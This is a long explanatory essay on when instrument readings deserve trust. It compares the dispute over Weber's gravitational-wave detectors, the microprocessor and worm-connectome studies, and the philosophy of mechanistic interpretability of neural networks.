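# Complete access without understanding: what makes readings of neural networks trustworthy

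## What scientific instruments had to prove, and what a neural network shows outright

A scientific instrument is any device or procedure that turns a state of the thing under study into a result people can use. Thermometers, radio telescopes and the programs that process a telescope's output are all instruments in this sense. Philosophers who work on the epistemology of experiment ask what warrant, or entitlement, anyone has to believe such a result. Their standard worry is the artifact, a result that comes from the apparatus or the method and has no counterpart in the thing studied. In 1981 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether we see through a microscope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) treats this as a question of how to tell a valid result from an artifact when the apparatus is complex.

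Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI, raise the question in an unusual form. Anyone who has a copy of a network can record every number inside it, as often as they like. Yet Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that the engineers who design these systems often cannot follow how they reach an answer, except by reading the text the systems produce along the way. Researchers have built methods for finding out what the internal numbers do, and these methods are also instruments in the sense above. Whether the old reasons for trusting instruments apply to them depends on what those reasons were meant to establish, which a dispute in physics from around 1970 helps to show.

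### Weber's bars and the experimenters' regress

Einstein showed in 1918 that general relativity allows gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that travel at the speed of light and very slightly distort any body they pass through. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with an apparatus that David Lindley describes in the American Physical Society's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*. Weber hung solid aluminium cylinders, about two metres long and one metre across, on steel wires, and fixed crystals around the middle of each to turn vibration into an electrical signal. A passing wave should make a cylinder vibrate at about 1,660 hertz. But heat also makes the cylinder vibrate by jostling its atoms. This changes its length by less than the diameter of a proton, and the signal Weber expected was not much larger than that.

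He therefore counted only movements above a threshold, and he compared bars in different places because the heat in one bar is unrelated to the heat in another. In 1969 he reported coincidences between a bar in Maryland and one at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away. Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660-Hz Gravitational* (1969) reported 17 significant coincidences in three months. A year later he reported 311 in seven months, concentrated towards the centre of the Milky Way. The evidence was weak from the start. Physics Today noted in March 1973 that the events were about as energetic as the average noise and that Weber's statistical argument contained a serious error, although a correct analysis still left more coincidences than chance would produce.

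Six other experiments looked for the waves and found nothing. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, puts Weber's rate of detection at about 1,000 times what physicists expected from general relativity. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, described errors in Weber's work in *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, an exchange of letters in Physics Today in December 1974. David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found that Weber's computer program wrongly paired certain events at the beginning or end of a record, and on one four-day tape this fault had produced nearly all of the coincidences. Weber had also announced an excess of coincidences between his antenna and Douglass's, but the matching events were four hours apart, because one laboratory's clock was on Eastern Daylight Time and the other's on Greenwich Mean Time. Garwin's colleague James Levine showed that choosing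 thresholds to maximize coincidences could also produce a false signal. He cut two streams of random numbers into 40 segments, picked the thresholds that gave the most coincidences in each segment, and obtained an excess of six standard deviations.

Weber replied in the same issue. He wrote that the corrected program still gave about eight events a day on the disputed tape, that he also had pen-and-ink records, and that Garwin's bar had a tenth of the mass of the smallest one at Maryland. His reply persuaded few physicists, and Franklin dates the consensus against him to 1975. Weber defended his results until he died in 2000. The first gravitational wave that physicists generally recognise reached the LIGO observatories on 14 September 2015. Trimble (2017), an astronomer and Weber's widow, records the date in *Wired by Weber*. That detection does not support Weber's events, which would have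 required many nearby explosions on the scale of supernovae.

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute and drew from it an argument he called the experimenters' regress. Feiten summarises the argument in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. To learn whether detectable waves reach the Earth, someone must build a good detector and look. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but whether that result is "waves" or "no waves" is still in dispute, so nobody can yet say which detector is good. The replications did not end the dispute by themselves, since Weber criticised all six and his critics faulted five of them.

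This circularity does not arise in every case. Collins also studied physicists who were building a type of laser that can vaporise concrete. Although they had great trouble getting one to work, they could easily tell when it did.

Several critics tried to settle the dispute over Weber's bars by calibration. They fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and recovered them from the output, whereas Weber's preferred method of analysis missed such pulses. Collins argues that this need not have worked, because a physicist could always dispute whether an artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave. One researcher did object that a jolt to one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole of it. Weber instead kept the detector and revised the description of the signal, inferring that real waves came as longer pulses than his critics assumed, which his method was better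 at catching. Ronald Drever, who ran one of the rival experiments, searched for longer pulses and found none.

Allan Franklin, Collins's main opponent, holds that the physicists made a reasoned judgment even though they followed no formal rule. He also considers the case unusual. He writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that in most experiments the calibration signal is clearly an adequate stand-in for the real one. Collins denies ever having called the critics irrational. His evidence for the regress includes interviews in which scientists judged each other's experiments by reputation, laboratory size, and even nationality. Feiten fairly objects that using such criteria does not show that scientific ones were missing.

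Franklin seems to have the better argument about Weber himself. The clock error and the programming fault count against Weber's data whether or not gravitational waves exist, and a physicist could find both without knowing whether they do. But exposing faults in one group's evidence did not show that anyone else's bar detector worked. To show that, the critics needed their artificial pulse to resemble a real gravitational-wave signal, so some of the circularity Collins described remains, though arguably less than he claimed.

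### Reasons for trusting a result

Franklin describes a set of strategies that physicists use to argue that a result is correct. The encyclopedia entry, which he wrote with Slobodan Perovic, adds two from Hacking, intervention and independent confirmation. No strategy or fixed combination of strategies guarantees that a result is correct, and physicists use as many as they conveniently can.

The strategies do not all support the same kind of belief. In *Instrumental Perspectivism*, Mitchell divides trust in an instrument into the reliability of the data it produces through causal contact with the thing studied and the warrant those data give to a hypothesis about that thing. In nuclear magnetic resonance, for example, an experimenter measures radio waves from hydrogen nuclei and infers from them where a protein's atoms are. The experimenter can be right about the radio waves but wrong about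 the protein. In the table, "presence" means that a strategy helps to show there is a signal, and "meaning" that it helps to show what the signal indicates.

| Strategy | Example | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A new spectrometer reproduces the known Balmer lines of hydrogen | Presence |
| Reproducing known artifacts | A chemist puts a sample in oil and finds the oil's own spectrum in the result | Presence |
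| Intervention | A biologist stains a cell and the image changes colour as expected | Presence, and meaning in part |
| Independent confirmation | The same dense bodies in cells appear under light and electron microscopes | Presence |
| Excluding error and alternatives | Scientists rule out faulty telemetry, lightning and dust as causes of apparent electric discharges in Saturn's rings | Both |
| A well-supported theory of the apparatus | Physicists can explain how an electron microscope forms its image | Both |
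| Statistical argument | Particle physicists came to require four standard deviations instead of three, because they were plotting so many graphs | Presence |

Some of these entries are a matter of judgment. Ruling out faulty telemetry shows that the transmission did not create the discharges, while ruling out lightning helps identify what they were. The stained cell shows that the image changes with the specimen, but only a biologist who already knows what the stain binds to can use it to tell what the specimen is made of. Levine's random numbers belong with the statistical argument because a researcher who tries enough thresholds will find an excess, much as one who plots enough graphs will find a bump.

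Franklin has two further strategies, which have more to do with what a reading means. Galileo's telescope might have produced spurious spots of light, but such spots would hardly have eclipsed one another like moons and obeyed Kepler's third law. When two experiments found the W boson in the 1980s, its mass agreed with the prediction from the theory of the weak force. In both examples, the reading fitted a good theory of the phenomenon, which people already had or soon acquired. Nobody yet has a comparable theory of what happens inside a language model.

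### What people can read out of a network

In outline, a neural network is a long calculation in layers. The input, such as a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular input are called activations. A neuron is one position in a layer's list, so a layer with 1,000 neurons yields 1,000 activations for each input. Researchers treat such a list as a vector, an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

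Access means being able to record these internal states and change them. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the inside of networks, compared his position with that of neuroscientists. A neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons and soon loses track of those neurons. Olah can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same unchanged neurons the next day. He can also read the strength of every connection and switch off a neuron or set it to any value, and a colleague in another city can work on exactly the same network. Weber's problem, whether a wiggle on the chart was a signal at all, hardly arises for a stored activation. The view that exact access reverses the instrument problem starts from this difference.

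None of this amounts to an explanation. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone could write down a language model in full as one enormous mathematical function and still be unable to explain what it does in a specific context. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three remaining steps: dividing the network into simpler parts (decomposition), proposing what each part does (description), and testing the proposal (validation). Decomposition is already difficult. Early researchers examined neurons, the obvious parts, one at a time and found that many are polysemantic, i.e., they respond to several different kinds of thing.

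A probe avoids the problem by starting from a property that the researcher names in advance, such as whether a word is a noun. The probe is a simple classifier that the researcher trains to predict this property from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about the property. Millière and Buckner illustrate the limit of this method with a pond. If someone threw block letters into the water, an observer with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but it would be odd to conclude that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a probe can find information in a network that doesn't affect what the network does next.

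One explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define it as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a proposed unit of what the network represents, often a direction in the space of activations. In the simplest model the activation vector h is a sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

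in which each w is the direction of one feature and each f is how strongly that feature is present. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up a little of the others.

This can still work if most features are absent most of the time. In the smallest case, two features share one neuron, and the first pushes the activation up while the second pushes it down. A positive value then indicates the first feature and a negative value the second, and the reading goes wrong only when both are present and partly cancel. Shi and colleagues show that as the features become rarer, this way of reading recovers almost all of the variation in each, whereas a purely linear reading never recovers more than half. How much usable information someone can get from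 the same exact number therefore depends on how they decode it. Shi and colleagues also caution that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, when features lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons.

Sparse autoencoders try to find features that nobody has named beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network. It takes an activation vector h, computes a long list of entries a₁, a₂, … of which most are zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up learned directions, one for each entry, in the proportions the entries give. Training looks for the directions and entries that minimise

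‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the price of using the entries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, explains why both terms are necessary. Without the first, the method could produce tidy labels that no longer preserve the activation. Without the second, it could spread every activation over a great many small entries. Researchers then try to put a name to each direction, typically by looking at the inputs that make its entry large.

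### One vector, two exact divisions

Take a layer with only two neurons, and suppose that for some input their activations are (3,1). The recording contains no error. The vector can be divided like this:

(3,1) = 3(1,0) + 1(0,1)

It can also be divided like this:

(3,1) = 2(1,0) + 1(1,1)

Both sums are exact. A researcher who records the activation again, to more decimal places, or on another computer gets (3,1) again and learns nothing new. Weber's critics could call for a heavier bar or a better clock because his measurements were in doubt, but the value of the activation is not.

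The choice between the divisions affects both how we interpret the network's state and what happens when we edit it. Suppose that (1,0) stands for French text. In the first division, the other part is (0,1), which might stand for a formal tone, so the input is strongly French and slightly formal. In the second, the other part is (1,1), which might stand for French legal prose. Deleting the other part leaves (3,0) in the first case and (2,0) in the second, so the later layers receive different numbers.

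A sparse autoencoder does choose between divisions, by favouring the one with the smaller penalty. Implementers often give every direction a length of one. The penalty for the first division is then 3 + 1 = 4. The direction (1,1) has length √2, so the penalty for the second is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A single direction through (3,1) would have an even smaller penalty of √10, or about 3.16. The penalty does not depend on whether the rest of the network uses any of these directions.

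Recording more inputs can help even when measuring a single input more precisely cannot. If multiples of (1,0) and of (1,1) often turn up on their own and multiples of (0,1) never do, the second division gives a shorter description of the whole collection. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, no training objective of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Identifiability means that the available evidence singles out one explanation, up to agreed equivalences. Good evaluation scores do not show which division is right either. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

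A sentence such as "this activation represents French" therefore contains three claims, which are better kept separate: that the number is right, that this is the right way to divide the network into parts, and that the part has a particular meaning or function.

Most of the argument over Weber's bars was about whether their readings were right. A raw activation reading is almost always right, but the quantities that researchers calculate from activations are less certain. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six ways such measurements fail by returning a plausible but wrong number with no error message. For example, in some network designs, a standard calculation of how much one component contributes can overshoot the true amount threefold. The evidence comes from four models within one research programme, so we don't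 know how common these failures are elsewhere.

*Is this the right division?* Weber faced a version of this question because he had to work out how much of a bar's motion came from heat, outside disturbance and gravitational waves. But physicists on both sides largely agreed on these possible causes. Researchers have no such list for a network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true division to find, which suggests that complete data allow more than one correct reading.

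Finding a part of a network does not establish what it means or does. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for what it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Millière and Buckner explain that, on mainstream philosophical accounts, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing and influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and if the network can get the thing wrong. An ordinary probe gives evidence only for the first condition. Olah gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of dog heads. It may detect the whole head, an ear, the way fur parts, or something in the background that tends to accompany dogs. He adds that researchers do not know the range of functions a neuron might have, so they cannot simply write down two hypotheses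 and test which is right.

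## What complete records of a microprocessor and a worm's nervous system did and did not explain

Unlike Olah with his dog-head neuron, engineers know what the parts of a computer chip do, because they designed the chip. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore studied a chip as if it were a brain. Many neuroscientists believed that their field mainly lacked data, and that larger recordings and better algorithms would reveal how the brain processes information. Nobody can test this belief on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. On the chip, Jonas and Kording could record everything and compare their results with what engineers already knew.

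### The chip and the standard of understanding

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, an eight-bit processor. It and the nearly identical 6507 ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing of several chips with hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced how its 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch that passes or blocks a current depending on the voltage at one of its three terminals. A simulation built from this wiring is accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three behaviours of one animal. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, at about 1.5 gigabytes a second.

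In several ways the chip should be easier to analyse than a brain. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and the chip behaves exactly the same way every time.

To judge the results, they needed a standard for what it means to understand a system. One came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists shooting many identical radios with metal particles at close range and recording which damaged parts went with which faults. By his standard, people understand a radio when they can repair a broken one. The equivalent for a brain region would be to describe its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them well enough to replace it with an artificial part.

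Another standard came from the neuroscientist David Marr, who, with Tomaso Poggio, distinguished three levels of explanation. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, such as adding numbers, which part of the 6502 does. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and internal representations the system uses. The 6502 adds in binary, and carries a 1 to the next column when a column adds up to more than 1. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In the 6502, small groups of transistors form logic gates, and groups of gates form one-bit adders. Knowing that the circuit adds isn't enough to repair it, but an engineer with only a list of its switches may never notice that it adds.

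Students of computer engineering learn how such parts make up the whole chip. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off. One instruction might make the arithmetic unit add the contents of two registers, which each store eight bits. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods of neuroscience would at least lead towards this description.

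### What seven analyses returned

Jonas and Kording began with the chip's wiring. Their 2015 paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, had introduced an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections, and had tested it on the part of the chip that contains three of its registers. The algorithm found several types of transistor. One type retains its state over time, two mostly serve as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse, and another controls how the registers exchange data with a shared line. These groupings correspond to real roles in the circuit. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and a list of types doesn't explain how a processor works. Jonas and Kording don't conclude that wiring diagrams are useless, since they needed one to run the simulation.

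Next they damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each of the three games. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. It stopped two games for another 200 transistors and only one game for 186. By the simplest reading of a lesion study, a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong if damaging it stops only that game.

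Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which are not specific to any game. Suppose that only Donkey Kong, of the three games, uses a certain instruction before its first frame. Damage to the circuit for that instruction would then stop only Donkey Kong, although a fourth game might need the same circuit, and so might Space Invaders a minute later. Whether a transistor seems specific to one game therefore depends on which games the researchers ran and for how long. The failure may not even show that the game needs the transistor's normal behaviour, because a transistor that is stuck on may stop the game through the current it now lets through.

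Neuroscientists often characterise a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate varies with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and plotted the firing rates against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single neat peak. However, none of the five they display is directly related to the brightness of the next pixel. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

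Two further analyses gave results much like those from brain recordings. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs had little or no correlation, yet a model that treated them as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Researchers often take the same pattern in real neurons as a clue to how neurons interact, but the interactions in the chip are very simple. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip, roughly as a brain scan does, they found rhythms particular to each region and a power-law relation between frequency and strength. Neuroscientists often read such a relation as a sign that a brain keeps itself near a critical point between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about the flow of information.

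Granger causality is a statistical test of whether one signal influences another, based on whether the first signal's past improves predictions of the second's future. Jonas and Kording applied it to five regions of the chip with known functions. It correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the test also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when it ran Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A researcher without the circuit diagram would have had little reason to trust the correct results more than the incorrect ones.

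Finally, they analysed all 3,510 transistors at once. Matrix factorization approximates a recording as a sum of a few patterns of activity that each rise and fall over time. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because, by inspection, that number gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. Some patterns closely followed the chip's two-phase clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. The processor depends on these signals, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they had the list of 25, and knowing that a chip has a clock doesn't explain how it adds.

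The tuning curves and some of the Granger arrows were misleading. The analyses correctly identified the transistor types and the clock signals, but that is much less than a student learns about how a processor works. A more detailed recording of the same ten seconds could not have fixed either problem, because it would have contained nothing new.

### How much follows from the chip study

More varied experiments might have helped. All the recordings come from the start-up of three games that nobody was playing, because the simulation was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. The recordings may therefore miss much of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording also call their use of the methods naive, and they expect that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled the code the processor was running. For instance, if a chip performs the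 same addition at every step, lesions can show which transistors are needed for addition.

But researchers could design that experiment only if they already suspected that the chip adds. Jonas and Kording think better theories would have been the most obvious help, because a researcher who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a paper on the design of AI systems, concludes that the main lesson is that the study had all the data it needed but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. That is probably too strong, because the three games exercised so little of the chip's behaviour.

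The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected that chips and brains are such different computers that it should be no surprise if they need different methods. Wanjek, in *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*, quotes him proposing the converse experiment, which is to study a brain with a logic analyser, an instrument engineers use to reverse-engineer chips. He says it would fail completely because a brain is not a digital chip. Sejnowski is right that the study can't show that the methods fail on brains. Jonas and Kording also advise caution about generalising, although they see little reason to expect the methods to do better on brains. But his example also helps explain why a complete record was not enough. A logic analyser turns voltages into ones and zeros, so it is useful only to someone who already knows that the device is digital.

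The study also depended on the chip having designers, who supplied the correct description and made the chip unusually easy to describe. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* (Coward, 2024) explains how people understand a computer without thinking about every transistor at once. Engineers describe it at several levels, and the higher descriptions are more approximate. They can translate between levels because every level involves the same two kinds of process, instructions and the reading or writing of data. None of the seven analyses produced such a translation. Coward argues that natural selection has given brains a comparable hierarchy, since brains also must save resources and change one behaviour without spoiling the others. If he is wrong, a brain may have no such tidy description, and a method's failure to find one would not count against the method.

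Kording later returned to the same chip with a narrower question. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) tested whether a method could work out from recordings alone which transistors affect which others. To find the true effects, they disturbed each distinct transistor in turn and noted which others behaved differently within the next half-cycle of the clock. Effects were rare, with about 300 causal pairs out of 36,000 in one stretch of the recording. They then trained a neural network on pairs from one half of the chip and tested it on the other half, at times outside the training data. They scored it by average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every causal pair above every other pair and would be less than 0.01 for guessing on that stretch. The trained network averaged 0.48 on Donkey Kong, against 0.13 for Granger causality, and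 did about as well on the other two games, which were not used in its training.

So the standard methods were part of the problem, because a better one got more from the same kind of record. However, it had to learn from known answers, which Wang and Kording could get only by intervening on the chip thousands of times. Its output is also just a list of pairs, which doesn't show that a group of transistors performs addition. The pairs also change over time. Transistor 452 affected many others at one moment but few or almost none at two earlier ones, although the wiring had not changed.

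### The worm, whose wiring diagram leaves things out

Since 1986, biologists have had a wiring diagram, or connectome, of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The diagram shows where neurons meet at synapses, the junctions through which they pass signals. Researchers spent a decade tracing the neurons with felt-tip pens on printed electron-microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*). According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the diagram had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's underside, and some later attempts to complete it assumed without justification that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest.

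Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They engineered worms in which light can activate a neuron and active neurons glow more brightly, then stimulated one neuron at a time and watched the others in the head. Across 113 animals, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 6% of the measured pairs were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, directly or indirectly.

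Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs counted as functionally unconnected. Some pairs showed large responses where a model built from the wiring predicted almost none. Over all pairs, the model predicted response sizes less accurately than guessing the average response would have.

A wiring diagram often doesn't show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. It also omits signals that travel outside the wiring. Neurons release small molecules called neuropeptides, which diffuse through the surrounding fluid to other neurons with the right receptors. When Randi and colleagues stimulated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded even though RID has no direct connection to them. In mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides,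 these responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this second network, which is dense and has several little-studied neurons among its hubs. The engineered worms that Randi and colleagues used move much more slowly than normal ones, so their signalling may differ too.

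It is less clear how much of the mismatch comes from missing connections. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model in which one neuron can directly influence another only where the diagram has a synapse. The strengths of these connections were fitted to the stimulation experiments. On animals left out of the fitting, the model captured individual neurons' responses 92% as well as the reproducibility of those responses allows. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections absent from the diagram did not improve the results. In the model, when a neuron responds to another with which it has no synapse, the signal passes through a chain of neurons in between.

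Randi and colleagues had also tried fitting the strengths and signs of the connections and still found poor agreement, but their simplifying assumptions and measure of success differed from those of the newer model. The mutants are good evidence that neuropeptides carry some signals, especially those from the neuron RID. Judging by the newer model, the diagram's main omission for the network as a whole may be the strength of the connections it already shows.

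The wiring and the signals also differ as networks. *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025) compared the "rich club" of each, a group of highly connected neurons that connect densely with one another. The two clubs had only one left-right pair of neurons in common. But the neurons of the worm's pharynx, its feeding organ, form a distinct community in both networks, according to a 2026 talk, *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*.

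Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that wiring diagrams are necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. They also describe a case in which wiring did reveal a function. Researchers studying the fruit fly's visual system used connections to sort its Dm3 neurons into three subtypes, and found that the fibres of each subtype run along an axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. They predicted from the wiring, without recording any activity, that these neurons help the fly to see shapes, and recordings from live flies later confirmed this. But the researchers already knew that the cells were part of a visual system and how its repeated columns correspond to points on the eye, whereas the methods applied to the 6502 used no knowledge of this kind.

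Researchers learned a great deal about the worm by measuring something new. They had nothing comparable left to measure in the chip, because its wiring diagram and the rule for a transistor are enough to calculate every later state from the present one and the inputs. Someone could do that calculation and still not know that the chip contains an adder. A trained neural network is like the chip, since its weights and input determine its activations. Jonas and Kording noted the resemblance in 2017 and wrote that the more complex networks were still completely opaque. But nobody designs the computation that a network learns in training, so researchers can't check their results against an engineers' description, as they can with the chip.

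## The view that exact access reverses the instrument problem

Weber had a theory before he had a signal. People who study neural networks are in almost the opposite position, with readings but no theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the strongest case that this is a new kind of scientific situation. They call mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by the causal processes inside it, a "strange science".

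### Empirical methods for a formal object

Natural sciences such as biology study physical things by observation and experiment, while formal sciences such as algebra study abstract systems by deducing consequences from axioms. Interpretability researchers mostly study neural networks as natural scientists would, even though a network is a mathematical function that anyone with the weights can write down in full. They watch how a network behaves, guess at the reason, and look for cases that would refute the guess, rather than proving theorems about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a reversal. Physicists look for a formalism to describe what they have observed, whereas interpretability researchers already have the formalism and make observations to understand it.

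It is strange that neural networks are hard to understand, given how well researchers can observe them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that "our observations are exactly precise and our experiments perfectly reproducible", and that researchers can also intervene anywhere in a network with as much precision as they like. A physicist in the same position would know all the fundamental particles and forces, see every particle with the naked eye, and move any atom at will, but might still be unable to explain a thunderstorm.

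With complete access to a network f, a researcher can always explain how an input x produces an output y by writing out every multiplication and addition in between. The resulting trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation, but they don't think it is a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The full recording of the 6502 chip had the same fault. In their view, a good explanation compresses the observations by exploiting regularities, so that someone could use it to reproduce them or predict new ones. To give such an explanation, researchers need the network's features, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to subatomic particles because people have to posit them and then look for evidence. Even complete access, then, doesn't reveal the right terms for describing what the network does.

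### Matching the steps as well as the answer

Anyone who proposes such terms needs a way to tell a real explanation from a story that happens to fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suppose that a network which has learned to handle new inputs already contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, called the ur-explanation, in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. To test this, the researcher uses the explanation to predict the activations at each layer, and compares these predictions with the network's actual activations over a stated range of inputs. A weaker property, behavioural faithfulness, requires only that the final outputs agree.

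Clock arithmetic shows the difference. Five hours after 9 o'clock, it is 2 o'clock. Most people would work this out by adding 9 and 5 to get 14 and then subtracting 12. Someone could also treat each number as a turn of the hour hand. Nine hours are 270 degrees and five hours are 150, for a total of 420 degrees. That is a full circle plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. The two procedures always give the same answer, so no test of outputs can tell them apart, but only the first produces 14 as an intermediate step.

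Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned this kind of arithmetic using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers by waves, much as the turning hand represents them by angles. An explanation that included 14 as an intermediate step would be behaviourally faithful to this network but still wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the Fourier account, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, as a plausible case of explanatory faithfulness. Testing for explanatory faithfulness requires good access, because it needs a recording of every stage, which few biologists have ever had.

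However, the straightforward explanation meets the definition perfectly, because the activations it predicts are the network's own. Researchers therefore have to ask for brevity as well as faithfulness, and a shorter explanation will usually match the activations less closely. They also can't use this match to choose between two ways of dividing the same activation, such as the two divisions of (3,1).

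Someone must then decide how close a match is close enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure the precision. An engineer who has to guarantee the behaviour of a safety-critical system needs a closer match than one who wants to monitor or steer a model roughly, so the best explanation depends partly on its intended use.

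### Does a network have one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless hold that each network has a unique ur-explanation. To argue for this, they adapt the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend scientific realism, the view that our best theories are approximately true and that the things they mention exist. For example, engineers rely on relativity to make satellite navigation work. If relativity were far from the truth, this success would be a miracle. An explanation that doesn't require a miracle is better, so relativity is probably close to the truth.

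Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply the argument to the network itself. A trained network resembles a theory in that it condenses a great deal of data into something that predicts new cases. Networks play Go at a superhuman level and write working code, which would be miraculous if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of these tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that successful networks contain real representations and a real explanation of their behaviour (the ur-explanation). They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. If it predicts the activations well at every layer, and the activations also behave like representations when someone intervenes on them, it would be another miracle for the explanation not to roughly match the ur-explanation.

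This gives a good reason to expect some structure in any network that succeeds on new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for exceptions, since networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb. But the argument doesn't show that the explanation is unique, because even if a successful theory is approximately true, another theory, in other terms, could be equally successful. To rule that out, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would need to show that no rival of similar simplicity predicts the activations as well. Their appendix lists uniqueness among its conclusions without showing this. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), reports that two teams gave explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but contradict each other.

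A success is also less miraculous when people have tried many explanations. A researcher who keeps the best of 1,000 candidate explanations may get a false success, as James Levine did with his random numbers. In a related objection, philosophers say Putnam's argument ignores how common false theories are to begin with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer by citing a later, probabilistic version that avoids the mistake. Applying that version to networks would still require an estimate of how often wrong explanations pass the tests, and nobody has a good one.

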